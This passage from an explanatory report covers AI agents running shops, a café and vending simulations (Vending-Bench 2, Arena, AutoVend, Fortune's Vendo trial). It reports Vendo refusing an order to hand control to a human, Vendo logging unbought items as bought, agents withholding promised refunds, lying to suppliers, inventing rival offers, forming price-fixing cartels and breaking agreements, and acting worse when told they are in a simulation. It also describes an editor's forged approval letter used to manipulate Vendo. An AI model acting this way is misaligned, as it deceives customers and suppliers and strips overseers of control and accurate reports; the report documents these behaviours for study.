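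The true loss was probably larger. The store's account started at $100,000, took in $25,000 and ended at $62,000, so $63,000 was spent. After the computing bill, that leaves $37,000 for everything else. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, and a single full-time clerk at $22 an hour would have earned about $15,000. Those two costs total about $45,000, before counting any stock Luna bought, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the store's bills separately.

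Luna has since moved to a much newer model. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the store's tablet, next to an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. The figure could be the remaining balance, which would mean the store has used up nearly $36,000 more since the figures Schäfer reported, or total revenue, which would mean it has sold very little since then. The photograph doesn't show whether the new model has improved Luna's buying and pricing.

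### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas prepared and served the food and drinks.

Within about a month, the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on an Associated Press report. Some of the spending was normal for opening a café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Petersson told Latent Space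 that Mona had also bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and that they had all rotted.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona lost track of what it had bought. This explanation is more convincing here than it was in the newsroom, because losing track of past orders naturally leads to repeat orders, though it doesn't explain why Mona ordered canned tomatoes at all.

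Better purchasing might not have saved the café. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November it was still making fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. If a typical customer spent $10, the café would take in less than $100 a day, which would hardly pay one barista for a morning. Andon Market's 800 sales in four months also average only about seven a day.

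### How Vending-Bench 2 measures a business

Simulations make it easier to compare models because every agent gets the same business. In Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Andon Labs' simulation from early 2025, an agent again starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, now for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers sometimes demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Unlike the original benchmark's score, it doesn't count unsold stock.

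| Model | Average final balance | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | Early 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | July 2026 |

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports the early scores, and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports the July result. Opus 5 scored about 40% higher than Opus 4.6. Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published a score for Fable 5.2, the model now running Luna.

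Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark that people could hardly do better, unless he meant only shops like Anthropic's.

### Lies, withheld refunds and price-fixing

Claudius gave customers in the newsroom too much, but some newer agents cheated theirs. When a simulated customer asked Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model promised one but never paid it. Its reasoning, the text a model writes before acting, included the phrase "every dollar matters". The refund was worth $3.50, according to the Latent Space interview.

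Other cases come from Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. They share suppliers and can email, trade with and pay one another. In Arena, Opus 4.6 coordinated bottled water prices with a rival. Petersson told Latent Space that deception and price-fixing had continued in every Anthropic model since, and almost never occurred with OpenAI's or Google's models. He added that an agent might simply be better at hiding such behavior.

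In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without cheating, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's models did not improve steadily either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and had largely stopped deceiving others, but it also earned less. It earned less partly because it coped badly with hostile agents, according to a post collected on the site Backlist, which cites Anthropic's report on the model. Opus 4.8 may therefore have been more honest but also easier to cheat, which would have been a problem in the Journal's newsroom.

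Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned with the next model, Fable 5, which invented a cheaper offer from a competing distributor to pressure a supplier. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

By July an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also undercut its competitors after proposing a minimum price. Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). This made Sol the cheapest seller and reduced its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64.

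Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 set its record of $11,182 in a separate test where it ran its business alone, so breaking agreements with rivals can't have contributed to it. Several reports confuse the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 reached $11,182 in a competitive simulation while fabricating supplier bids, ignoring complaints and breaking agreements with rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also presents the $11,182 as a result of the competition. TechFeed correctly separates the two tests.

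The instructions explain some of this behavior. Petersson said that agents stopped cheating when Andon Labs told them it would score them only on ethics, and cheated more when it told them to put profit above everything. They behaved even worse when the company told them they were in a simulation and their actions affected nobody. The same model might therefore behave more honestly in a real shop, although Backlund doubted that models would always recognize when they were in the real world.

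The newer agents might still give in to a determined customer, because ignoring one complaint about a chocolate bar is much easier than resisting hours of messages from Katherine Long.

### AutoVend's 20 machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compares AI agents with a conventional computer program. One agent runs 20 simulated vending machines in factories, schools, homes, shops and offices for 180 days. The agent starts with 40,000 Chinese yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. The simulated demand is based on six months of real sales from 99 machines, but the researchers assumed how strongly customers react to prices.

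Goods reach a shared warehouse three days after the agent orders them, and the agent then has to send a worker to load them into a machine. Each visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day, however much the worker loads. If a snack earns 2 yuan in profit, a visit needs to produce 18 extra sales to cover its cost. The agent also pays rent on the machines and the warehouse, and a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired product it sells. Its score is its cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock.

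The competing program uses a standard formula for deciding how much to stock:

target chance of meeting demand = cost of a missed sale ÷ (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold item)

If a missed sale costs 3 yuan in lost profit and an unsold item costs 1 yuan, the program stocks enough to meet demand 75% of the time. It updates its sales estimates using data from the last 30 days, restocks weekly and tries small price changes to see which bring in more profit.

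| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Compared with the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 47% more |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | — |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 30% less |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 37% less |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 51% less |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 57% less |

The models' results are averages of three runs. Every run ended with more than the 40,000 yuan it started with, but of the 15 runs, only GPT-6.1 Sol's three beat the program.

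Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the best prices for the goods on its shelves and wasted very little. But its machines were empty about a quarter of the time, even when it had suitable products in the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol priced its goods worst by the same measure but kept its machines well stocked with products people wanted. Good pricing, which Claudius lacked, was therefore not enough to make an agent a good shopkeeper.

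The individual mistakes look more like Mona's than Claudius's. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it had 2,158 in its warehouse and hadn't sold any for weeks. DeepSeek paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM tried to send out more of a product than it had, corrected the error and repeated it five days later.

Backlund had said in 2025 that a fixed algorithm could run a vending machine, and it would have been a better choice than four of these five models. GPT-6.1 Sol is the exception. Based on the earnings per dollar that Shi and colleagues report, its computing cost about $240 per run, a small fraction of what it earned. Luna's computing cost more than its store's revenue. But AutoVend's customers can only choose whether to buy, and can't ask for a discount.

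### Another newsroom tries to break an agent

The trial most like the Journal's took place at Fortune, before a conference in June 2026. About 25 editors and reporters tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose task was to get items for attendees. Lichtenberg, who wrote about the trial, doesn't name the model behind Vendo.

The staff immediately tried to break Vendo. It refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused when told to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Petersson said that a self-preservation instinct might be "great news", but an agent that won't hand over control when its legitimate owner asks would be a much worse problem than one that gives away snacks.

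The forged letter resembles Long's board minutes, and Vendo's refusal is the best public evidence, though not strong evidence, that a later agent can resist this kind of trick. Claudius and Seymour Cash also recognized the minutes as probably fake, and gave in only after more discussion. Lichtenberg doesn't say whether the Fortune editor kept trying after the first refusal. Vendo was also buying supplies for an event, and Lichtenberg mentions no prices that the journalists could have talked down to zero.

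Vendo had trouble with routine orders. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson conceded that it works well on a single task but struggles when people ask for a hundred things in parallel. In the Journal's newsroom, nearly 70 people had been able to send Claudius requests in parallel for most of three weeks.

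No newer model seems to have faced customers like that in a shop where it also set the prices. Members of the public could try the Journal's tricks on Luna or Mona, but neither has had many customers.
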